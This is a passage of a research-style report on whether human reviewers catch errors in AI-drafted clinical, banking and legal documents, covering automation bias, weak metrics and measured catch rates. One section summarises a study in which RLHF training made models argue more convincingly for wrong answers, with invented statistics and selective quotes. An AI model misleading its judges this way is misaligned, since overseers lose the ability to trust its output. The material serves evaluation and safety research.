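Banks also have to explain why they investigate or dismiss a warning of possible money laundering. These explanations resemble memos because they combine figures, policy and a recommendation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared three ways of drafting them.

| Method | Numerical errors | Invented policy | Sentences whose cited evidence contained the stated details |
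|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| With retrieved evidence and tests that change or remove key facts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The language model alone had no access to the policy documents, so its invention of policy isn't surprising. A bank that asks for a memo without supplying its validation standards would run the same risk. The measure in the last column is fairly lenient because it only requires a sentence's names and figures to appear in the cited evidence. "The customer explained the $9,000 transfer" would pass even if, according to the evidence, the customer had not explained it. Torres and colleagues also used synthetic transactions and unnamed language models, and no investigators reviewed the explanations, so the improvement is more informative than the exact rates.

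### A fair test of AI-assisted validation

If a bank introduces an AI agent and its validators start finding more faults, the agent may not deserve the credit. To use an agent, the bank first has to organise its evidence digitally, and it may add automated tests at the same time. Those changes would help without a language model. Ahmadi Achachlouei therefore proposes comparing three arms:

- P0 is the bank's current manual practice.
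- P1 adds organised records and mandatory automated tests that always give the same result for the same input, with no language model.
- P2 is identical to P1 except that an agent performs one additional task.

The difference between P0 and P1 is the benefit of better records and testing, and only the difference between P1 and P2 can be due to the agent. The agent's draft is scored before anyone edits it, and the agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the automated tests did not report it.

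No agent has taken this test yet. Ahmadi Achachlouei has tried the scoring on five scripted behaviours, using six versions of an invented credit model that contain five faults in total. The automated tests in P1 report three of the faults. One is a coding error that puts borrowers who use exactly 80% of their credit limit in the wrong risk band, which understates their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The tests do not report the other two, which are the false calibration claim and a study that lacks the evidence needed to judge how a location variable affects different groups.

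| Scripted behaviour | Faults found (of 5) | Faults found beyond P1 (of 2) | Harmless differences flagged (of 14) | Unnecessary requests | False developer claims adopted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the test results | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Flags every difference | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts the developers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

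The four flawed behaviours look equally good on total faults found, although none of them adds anything to the automated tests. The last is the most dangerous in a memo because it reports real faults but also passes on the developers' false claims. The scoring counts a false claim as adopted even if the draft disputes it in another paragraph, which seems right for a document that managers may read only in part.

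When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automated calibration test to P1, the script that repeats test results reported four faults instead of three. The script itself had not changed, but in a comparison with manual work alone, it would have looked like a better agent.

These results show that the scoring can distinguish between behaviours its author scripted for the test, but real agents may fail in ways nobody scripted. Earlier versions of the test passed all their own checks despite serious defects. In one, the comparison program never ran the model it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed, much like the stress test in Okpala and colleagues' log.

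The planned pilot would have one agent review 12 families of invented cases, with two versions of each. Two validators would score the drafts without knowing which arm they came from. The pilot is too small to establish that an agent is safe. Even if the agent made no serious mistake in any of the 12 families, its true failure rate could, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent families without a failure.

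The agent would also have to save enough staff time to pay for itself. If it costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour, a bank that does ten validations needs to save ($100,000 ÷ 10 + $100) ÷ $150, or about 67 hours, on each one. A bank that does 50 needs to save 14 hours on each. These are net savings, after subtracting the time validators spend checking and correcting the agent's drafts.

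## Why do wrong drafts read as correct?

Many errors in AI drafts are as hard to see as the wrong AUC in Okpala and colleagues' validation log, for three reasons. Models tend to make mistakes that resemble what the reviewer expects to read. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's answer, perhaps more so when it sounds confident. And the scores hospitals and law firms use to judge their drafts often measure something other than agreement with the record. More reviewing time might make reviewers less trusting, but it wouldn't make an error such as a wrong dose easier to see.

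### Mistakes that look like the usual answer

A model that fills a gap in the record with the usual wording makes an expected-value error ("expected" in the everyday sense, not the statistical one). The doctors' comments in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* include several likely examples besides the blanks that GPT-4 filled in. One summary said a patient had received a painkiller that the doctor ordered but nobody gave. Another called a patient a former smorker instead of a former drinker who had never smoked. A third reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. Staff usually give the drugs that doctors order, and "former smoker" is probably far more common in medical notes than "former drinker". Not every error fits this pattern. GPT-4 also reported a negative result on a bedside eye-movement examination as positive, and there is no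 obvious reason to expect that.

Wrong treatment plans can easily read as correct. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, used Llama 3.3 to write plans from the unfinished notes of 20 eye-clinic patients, and judged six of the plans unsafe. For a patient on steroid eye drops, the doctor wanted a review in two weeks, but the model's plan was to check the eye pressure in four to six weeks. Another patient needed an urgent operation to remove a tube, and the model wrote "Return to clinic in 6 months." Either plan would be unremarkable in another patient's notes. The model was predicting plans rather than summarising existing ones, so six in 20 is not an error rate for summaries. Satheakeerthy and colleagues also worry that clinicians will struggle to find errors in large blocks of AI text, but they did not test this.

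Invented numbers can look just as ordinary. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They evidently did not trust nurses to catch an invented temperature that looked believable.

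When the record states a fact once and clearly, models rarely replace it with what they learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), six models answered questions using a supplied document. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer 4.1% to 7.4% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source text in 94% to 100% of cases. Models are therefore more likely to wrongly fill in an expected value when the record omits the fact or when they never receive the relevant page.

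Records that contain both an old and a new value cause a different problem. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It measured how likely each model was to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with either day, and compared the results with those for texts in which Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day was 1.8 to 10 times likelier, relative to the correct day, than in the comparison texts. The models may still have usually given the correct day, since an unlikely answer can become ten times likelier and remain unlikely. But the result suggests that an explicit correction does not fully remove the old value's influence. A lease and its amendment, or a plan that the ward later changed, may be harder for models to handle, since the older document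 often has no marker showing that it is out of date.

A draft can contradict the patient's record without any error in grammar or layout. "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" and "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" are both correctly spelled, both real prescriptions, and both fit under the heading "Medication". Only the patient's record can show which is right. Omissions are even harder to notice. In the emergency study, the two with the highest harm scores were an alert that had summoned the stroke team and a measurement of the pressure inside a patient's eye, and the summaries still made sense without them.

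### Automation bias

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) writes that automation bias was first a concern in aviation. The best-known medical experiment is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a category on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

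| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions may have helped, which would account for some of the gap, so wrong ones probably did less harm than a fall from 80% to 20% implies. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far more often than real systems are, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

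The experiment also tested the reading of images, not prose. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions with the mammogram in front of them, so seeing the source did not always prevent the error. However, a mammogram needs interpretation, and a doctor who is unsure may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion. A chart entry of "2.5 mg" leaves much less room for doubt, provided the reviewer opens the chart.

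A study described by Sánchez is a closer parallel to omissions. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. A reviewer might treat a drug's absence from a summary in the same way. The study was small, though, and deliberately included many AI errors.

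Experience protects some readers better than the mammography results suggest. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are immune, but the result is a reason not to assume that a senior lawyer and a first-year doctor will be equally easy to mislead.

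The nearest evidence on written advice comes from a randomised trial in the same review. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For about half of the physicians, the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because there was no untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

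Doctors also ignore good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 should have done much better if they had accepted its answers. The heart surgeons in Gao and colleagues' study also didn't defer to AI when they marked down correct dates. People seem to trust machines too much in some cases and too little in others, and they have trouble telling these cases apart.

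### Confident wording and persuasive arguments

None of these experiments shows that good prose makes automation bias worse. Sánchez calls this a plausible concern that the reviewed studies did not test directly. Two older experiments from outside medicine and law address the question more closely.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. Hidden instructions made some outputs assertive and others cautious. Paid online workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error themselves. The workers found too few factual errors and "inconsistencies" (places where the output misrepresented its source material). They missed more of both in assertive text and fewer in cautious text.

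Inconsistency in this sense is the kind of error that a reviewer of AI drafts has to find, so the result is more relevant than most. But the study has weaknesses. The researchers who had the hypothesis also supplied the "correct" answers. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they differed in more than tone. The workers were not professionals and had no patient or client to worry about. The models are also several generations old.

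In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can teach a model to sound right when it is wrong. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first model to score well on the predictions. The researchers had 35 people judge answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The judges could see the passage but had only three minutes. Ten students also judged short computer programs, with ten minutes for each.

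| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were little, if any, more accurate, but their arguments were more coherent. Some included invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

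The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so workload alone can't explain the difference.

It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The software cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. The model in training could therefore still learn to be persuasive, but could hardly learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general chatbot ratings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training,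 instead of staying at about 50%.

The critics did not repeat the experiment with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. Their criticism weakens the claim about standard training much more than the observation about readers. The judges did accept more wrong answers when the arguments were better, even with the passage available and the same time limit. But better arguments are different from smoother sentences, and discharge summaries seldom argue for anything, so this finding may not apply to them.

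Newer work supports the idea that readers rely on appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that information about an argument's source biased people's judgement of its logic more than it biased language models' judgement. The people were also about equally confident whether or not the argument contained a fallacy. If the same is true of reviewers, their confidence is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

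### Scores that barely notice a reversed meaning

Many evaluations of AI drafts use ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or phrases a draft shares with a reference text. In its simplest form, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A score of 1 means the two texts contain the same words.

Suppose the reference is "CT of the head shows no evidence of bleeding or fracture", which has 11 words.

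| Draft | Calculation | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CT of the head shows evidence of bleeding or fracture." | 2 × 10 ÷ (10 + 11) | 0.95 | Reversed |
| "Head CT was negative for haemorrhage and broken bones." | 2 × 2 ÷ (9 + 11) | 0.20 | The same |

The dangerous draft scores almost five times as high as the harmless one. The missing "no" would lower the score even less in a real document. A 200-word summary that matched the reference except for that one missing word would score 0.997.

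Some scores, such as BERTScore, are meant to compare meanings using a language model's numerical representation of each word. They can have the same weakness. *When Less is More* (2026) tested models that compress a text into a numerical form from which another model reconstructs it. Some reconstructions replaced an unusual fact with a common one, so that a white strawberry became red. Others moved an exception, so that "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" could become a claim that Thorin is funny and the dwarves aren't. An abstract might attach a carve-out to the wrong party in a similar way.

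At the mildest level of compression, the largest of five Qwen models scored highest on all four similarity measures, with a near-perfect BERTScore of 0.998, but it was the least faithful. On questions about facts that the researchers had altered in the source, its reconstructions led to the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 83% or 84% for the smaller models. A high similarity score can therefore accompany a loss of faithfulness. This does not show that larger models write worse summaries, because a model that drafts a summary can read the original words.

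Such scores are appealing because they take almost no effort to compute. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, point out that BLEU (a similar measure) and ROUGE miss clinical implications, but that human review is too slow for large collections. A physician reviewed 100 of their AI-drafted replies to patients and found at least one error in 57, though this rate is not typical because software had already flagged errors in half of the sample. The physician found clinical reasoning errors in 54 messages and communication or readability problems in only 16, so a score that rewards good wording would not have measured the most common problem.

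### Ratings and edits

Asking people to rate overall quality doesn't solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in them. They estimated that refusals to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. In their second experiment, quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the text sounded. A doctor would presumably give more weight to a wrong dose than an online worker gave to a wrong product feature, but only after noticing it. The UCSF physicians' nearly equal ratings likewise didn't reflect the extra errors in the AI narratives.

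General impressions can also distort a search for particular errors. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different request. The workers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people form an early opinion of a text and let it influence their other judgments. The same habit might lead reviewers to find fewer errors in a well-organised draft.

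Organisations that use AI drafts often record the edit distance, which measures how much the reviewer changed before signing, and the acceptance rate, which is the share of drafts that went through, sometimes with minor changes. These figures can help show whether people like a tool, but they don't distinguish a correct draft from one whose errors nobody noticed.

In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and reviewers edit a draft only if they find one. The tool's acceptance rate, the share of drafts that go through unchanged, rises as reviewers miss more errors. It is 70% if they catch every error, 85% if they catch half, and 100% if they catch none.

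Another problem with edit distance is that the size of a change has little to do with its importance. A doctor may change fifty words for style without correcting anything, but restoring the missing "no" in the CT report changes only one. Measuring how many errors remain requires comparing signed documents with their records, or planting errors in drafts and counting how many remain after review.

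### People trust human documents too

A fair objection is that none of this is unique to AI. Doctors rely on each other's notes, lawyers rely on paralegals' abstracts, and both contain plenty of mistakes. The best evidence for this objection is an experiment in Sánchez's review, in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether researchers credited it to an AI system or to a human expert.

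People also write good summaries. In a study by Shemtob and colleagues, raters compared summaries of invented GP records and gave the AI version the higher overall rating in only 25 of 70 cases. An error might be just as hard to notice in a polished human summary.

The objection is probably right about readers, and it is a good reason not to blame every missed error on the novelty of AI, but it is a weaker defence of how organisations use AI drafts. When a junior doctor writes a summary and a senior one signs it, two people have had a chance to notice that the apixaban should have stopped, and one of them may have been on the ward when it did. If a model writes the draft, the signing doctor may be the first person to think about it. A human author can also flag an uncertain date, whereas a model may supply one without any sign of doubt. The same amount of trust can therefore let more errors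 through when a model writes the draft, even if human authors deserve no more trust than models.

### Fluency or workload?

A tired reviewer with forty drafts to sign could miss errors in any style of writing. To test whether fluency itself causes misses, researchers would have to vary the wording and the workload separately. They could write a polished and a clumsy version of each draft from one set of records, with the same facts and planted errors, and give reviewers either two minutes or ten. The percentages below are invented and show the share of errors reviewers would catch if each explanation were right.

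| Explanation | Polished, 2 minutes | Clumsy, 2 minutes | Polished, 10 minutes | Clumsy, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wording matters | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only workload matters | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Polish matters only in a hurry | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last possibility would be good news, since an employer can give people more time but can't easily ask for worse prose. We can't tell from either experiment which row is right, because neither varied the time. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone, but the content changed with it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the arguments changed in substance as well as style.

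The drafts would also need plenty of correct sentences, because clumsy writing might make reviewers suspicious of everything, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The software should record when reviewers open the source. If they open it less often for polished drafts, fluency is discouraging source checks, and making those checks compulsory might remove most of the effect. If they open the right passage just as often and still approve the error, the problem is in how they compare the two texts. The researchers could also tell half of the reviewers that a colleague wrote the draft, which would directly test the comparison with human documents.

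## How many of the errors do human reviewers catch?

In the clearest test so far, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in a set of AI drafts. But the test had only 20 participants and four errors, and the drafts were replies to patients' messages, not discharge summaries. Other researchers have studied how doctors edit AI drafts, mostly without knowing how many errors the drafts contained. That number is needed to calculate a catch rate, which is the share of errors a reviewer removes before signing or sending a document.

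### Errors that doctors sent to patients

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, by Biro and colleagues (April 2025), reports a simulation that tested how many errors physicians catch in AI-drafted replies to patients. It is separate from their 2025 audit of two ambient scribes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the participants were practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each received 18 fictitious patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained a significant error.

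| Error in the reply | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medicine | A careful reading of the reply |
| Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current advice |
| No recognition that the symptoms might mean a blood clot | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| A stomach bug as the explanation for a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | The patient's message and medical knowledge |

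Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, as epocrates reports, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%, depending on the error. Only five physicians picked up the child's ketoacidosis. One physician fixed all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the average share missed as 66.6%. (This is slightly too low to fit the other numbers. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, the average must be at least 67.5%.)

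Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty replies unedited. For each error, at least four others edited the reply but still sent the error. A hospital that treats any edit as proof of proper review would have counted those edited replies as checked.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. At least 17 of the 20 physicians must therefore have both trusted the AI and sent a reply with an error in it.

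Two-thirds is still a rough figure. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 18% to 57%. If five catch it, the interval is 11% to 47%. Testing more physicians would narrow these ranges, but the study would still cover only four errors, and another four might have been much easier or harder to notice.

A reply to a patient also differs from a discharge summary because it answers a short message, and a doctor can judge most of it from general knowledge. Three of the four errors were bad medical advice, which a doctor could recognise without a chart. A doctor can't use general knowledge to spot a discharge summary's mistake about which drugs the ward stopped, so doctors might catch fewer errors of that kind. But the doctor who signs a summary has often treated the patient, whereas nobody in the simulation had met theirs. It is hard to say which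 difference matters more.

### Does editing remove the errors?

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied the hospital course, the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A tool from Epic, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drafted it for 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) then edited these drafts and the versions by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes with each patient's chart and then 3 minutes to edit each text, with instructions to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations.

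The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI drafts were better to begin with. But eight senior hospital doctors also compared the edited versions, after spending 10 minutes with the chart themselves. On confabulations, they rated the doctors' version better in 52 of 200 comparisons, usually only slightly, and the AI version better in 19. They rated the two even in 129. The edited AI versions were more complete, and the combined scores showed no clear difference.

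The experiment doesn't establish that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct, though lead author William Small may be right to warn of this in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Nobody counted the confabulations before the residents started editing. If the AI drafts began with four each and the doctors' drafts with two, and the residents removed half of each, the AI versions would end up with twice as many even though the residents had been equally careful with both. The residents also didn't know which texts were written by AI, so they can't have trusted them for that reason unless they guessed.

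Some of the errors were probably specific to the old software. It summarised summaries of the notes because the models could not process a whole chart, and this often muddled the order of events. The senior doctors attributed many of the confabulations to sequencing errors and awkward wording.

Researchers in Seoul counted the errors in their AI drafts and found few. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians manually write discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, the physicians edited drafts for the same cases, in a different order, written by a small model based on Llama 3. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

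One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a catch rate of 83%, but with only six physicians the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%, and it applies only to this error. All six had written up the same patient by hand earlier in the session, so they were more likely than most reviewers to know that there was no splint.

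Another six drafts left something out. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in 36 handwritten notes, and 21 of those didn't have them either. They conclude that the items were probably unimportant. They may be right, but a physician who would leave an item out of a handwritten note is also unlikely to add it to a draft. The researchers checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the missing items, so the study doesn't show how often physicians caught omissions, the more common error.

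Three senior emergency doctors then scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Handwritten note | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The loss of correctness was tiny, and the raters didn't agree well about it (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also saw each raw draft six times, once for each physician. When Song and colleagues used only the first set of scores for each case, the raw and edited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. There is no sign that editing made the drafts more correct, perhaps because there was so little to correct, but the evidence is too weak to say that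 the physicians made them worse.

Shortening a draft also makes it harder to say what counts as catching an error. The NYU residents cut the AI texts from 282 words to 237 on average. A resident who deletes a sentence for being wordy could remove a wrong date without noticing it. Cutting for length could also remove information the GP needs.

### Noticing a mistake and leaving it in

Reviewers let through some errors that they have seen. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change. The surgeons changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) when they edited directly and 51 (35.4%) when they gave instructions.

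Reviewers caught some serious mistakes. One draft falsely stated that no needle would go into the eye. Another said to eat nothing for six hours before the operation, when two hours is enough. But one surgeon, who advises patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

Many of the untouched drafts may have been fine, so the 23.6% is not a catch rate. Other surgeons in the study rated the edited answers as more accurate than those written from scratch. They rated seven answers harmful with direct editing and five with instructions, compared with 14 from scratch. The drafts also had no patient record to contradict, so the study tested the surgeons' knowledge and standards rather than their ability to check a source.

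Counting only the errors left in the final text does not separate errors that reviewers overlooked from errors they noticed but left in. Some of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation might have seen the misspelt medicine and assumed the patient would understand. It seems much less likely that they knowingly left in the error about the child with ketoacidosis. The difference matters to an employer because a clearer standard might help a doctor who notices an error and leaves it, but not one who never sees it.

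In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 44% of the 141 doctors who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, 41% said they corrected nearly every note, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer. These figures don't show what share of the errors the doctors caught, because they could report only the errors they had found. The least careful doctors may therefore have reported the fewest errors.

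### How much the design matters

The four experiments differ in nearly everything that might affect a catch rate.

| Study | Known errors | What reviewers could check against | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 in 18 replies | The patient's message | About a third |
| Small and colleagues | Not counted | The chart, for 10 minutes before editing | Unknown |
| Song and colleagues | 1 invention and 6 omissions in 50 notes | A simulated record and their own earlier work on the case | Invention: 5 of 6 physicians. Omissions: unknown |
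| Sharma and colleagues | Not counted | Their own knowledge | Unknown |

Only the NYU residents had a strict time limit, and their 10 minutes is not long to read the chart of a stay that averaged nearly six days. The other doctors also spent little time on review. The median in Seoul was 32 seconds per note, and the Indian surgeons averaged 28 seconds per answer when they edited directly. That is enough time to read a short text, but hardly enough to compare each statement with a record. None of the researchers varied the review time, so it is unclear how many more errors a longer review would catch.

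The 22% share of faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation is realistic. In Fox and colleagues' audit, 31.3% of the scribes' notes had a verified error, and in Seoul at most 14% of the drafts did. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as models make fewer of them.

Reviewers probably also catch more errors when they expect them. The NYU residents knew they were supposed to remove confabulations, and some still got through. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions whether Biro and colleagues warned the physicians about errors or let them consult a chart. If the physicians were warned, doctors in an ordinary clinic would probably catch fewer errors.

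The definition of a catch can change the result even more. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians worked through written neurocritical-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The catch rate is under 1% if a catch means detecting the manipulation, or about 50% if it means avoiding the harmful choice, perhaps by luck. These physicians were judging advice about what to do next rather than checking a document against its source.

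### The missing tests of notes and summaries

Biro and colleagues' experiment would be simple to repeat with clinical notes, but the field has been slow to do it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that evaluations of scribes concentrate on the first draft, although other doctors and software use the signed note. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, write that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in the scribe notes they sign. They have no results yet, but propose simulated consultations followed by notes with planted omissions, inaccuracies and inventions. The trainees would also rate how thoroughly they had checked each note and compare that with how many errors they had found.

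A newer blog post, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, late October 2026), states that human reviewers do not catch specific AI errors before emergency discharge papers reach patients. The claim fits the results of the simulation, but a blog post is weak evidence for a catch rate.

### Lawyers and bank validators

There is even less evidence for legal documents. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, writes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failures. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that whether it is sensible to rely on a tool depends on both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A lawyer who rewrote every draft from scratch would have a high catch rate but gain nothing from the drafts.

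Williams adds that careful reading won't reveal a missing case, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research.

Some errors get past reviewers and into court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. But we can't calculate a catch rate from this count, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public trace. A thousand faulty filings would remain if reviewers caught 50% of 2,000 faulty drafts or 99% of 100,000.

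The survey of law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) has the same weakness as the survey of British GPs. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who never had rated theirs at 2.8, but the survey didn't test how well either group checked. Bad experiences may make people more careful, or careful students may find more fabrications.

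The contract studies didn't measure how many errors lawyers catch, because neither asked a lawyer to correct a faulty abstract. Vals AI had lawyers extract terms from agreements themselves, and *LegalHalluLens* scored what models extracted. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) comes closest to the right task. It describes a prototype that helps legal professionals compare an AI summary with a witness's testimony. In one example, a summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the testimony supports only the amount and not the words "life insurance". A researcher could plant such errors and count how many of them lawyers correct, but the paper reports no such trial.

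The best available evidence for banks is one anecdote. Okpala and colleagues say they verified every output of their validation agents, but the log they published still contains an incorrect AUC. Ahmadi Achachlouei's planned pilot wouldn't measure what share of errors validators catch, because it would score the agent's drafts before anyone edited them.

### Which catch rates are believable?

The best estimate is that primary care physicians catch 25% to 35% of bad advice and similar errors in short replies to patients, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 11% or as high as 57%. Radiologists caught wrong AI suggestions at about the same rate in the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews. Doctors might catch five in six conspicuous fabrications in short notes if they have just written up the same case themselves.

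There is no comparable figure for a changed dose, a missing plan or a dropped condition in a discharge summary, or for any error in a contract abstract or a model-risk memo. The 83% from Seoul is a poor substitute because it comes from a single error and the physicians knew the case unusually well. The one-third from Biro and colleagues' simulation is a more cautious assumption, although it could also be too high or too low.

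The number of faulty notes that doctors sign depends heavily on the catch rate. Suppose 31 of every 100 notes have one error each, roughly the share in Fox and colleagues' audit. If doctors catch a third of the errors, they will sign about 21 faulty notes. If they catch five in six, they will sign about five. At the lower catch rate, the AI scribe would have to make errors in fewer than eight of every 100 notes for doctors to sign only five faulty ones.

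## Which review practices catch more errors?

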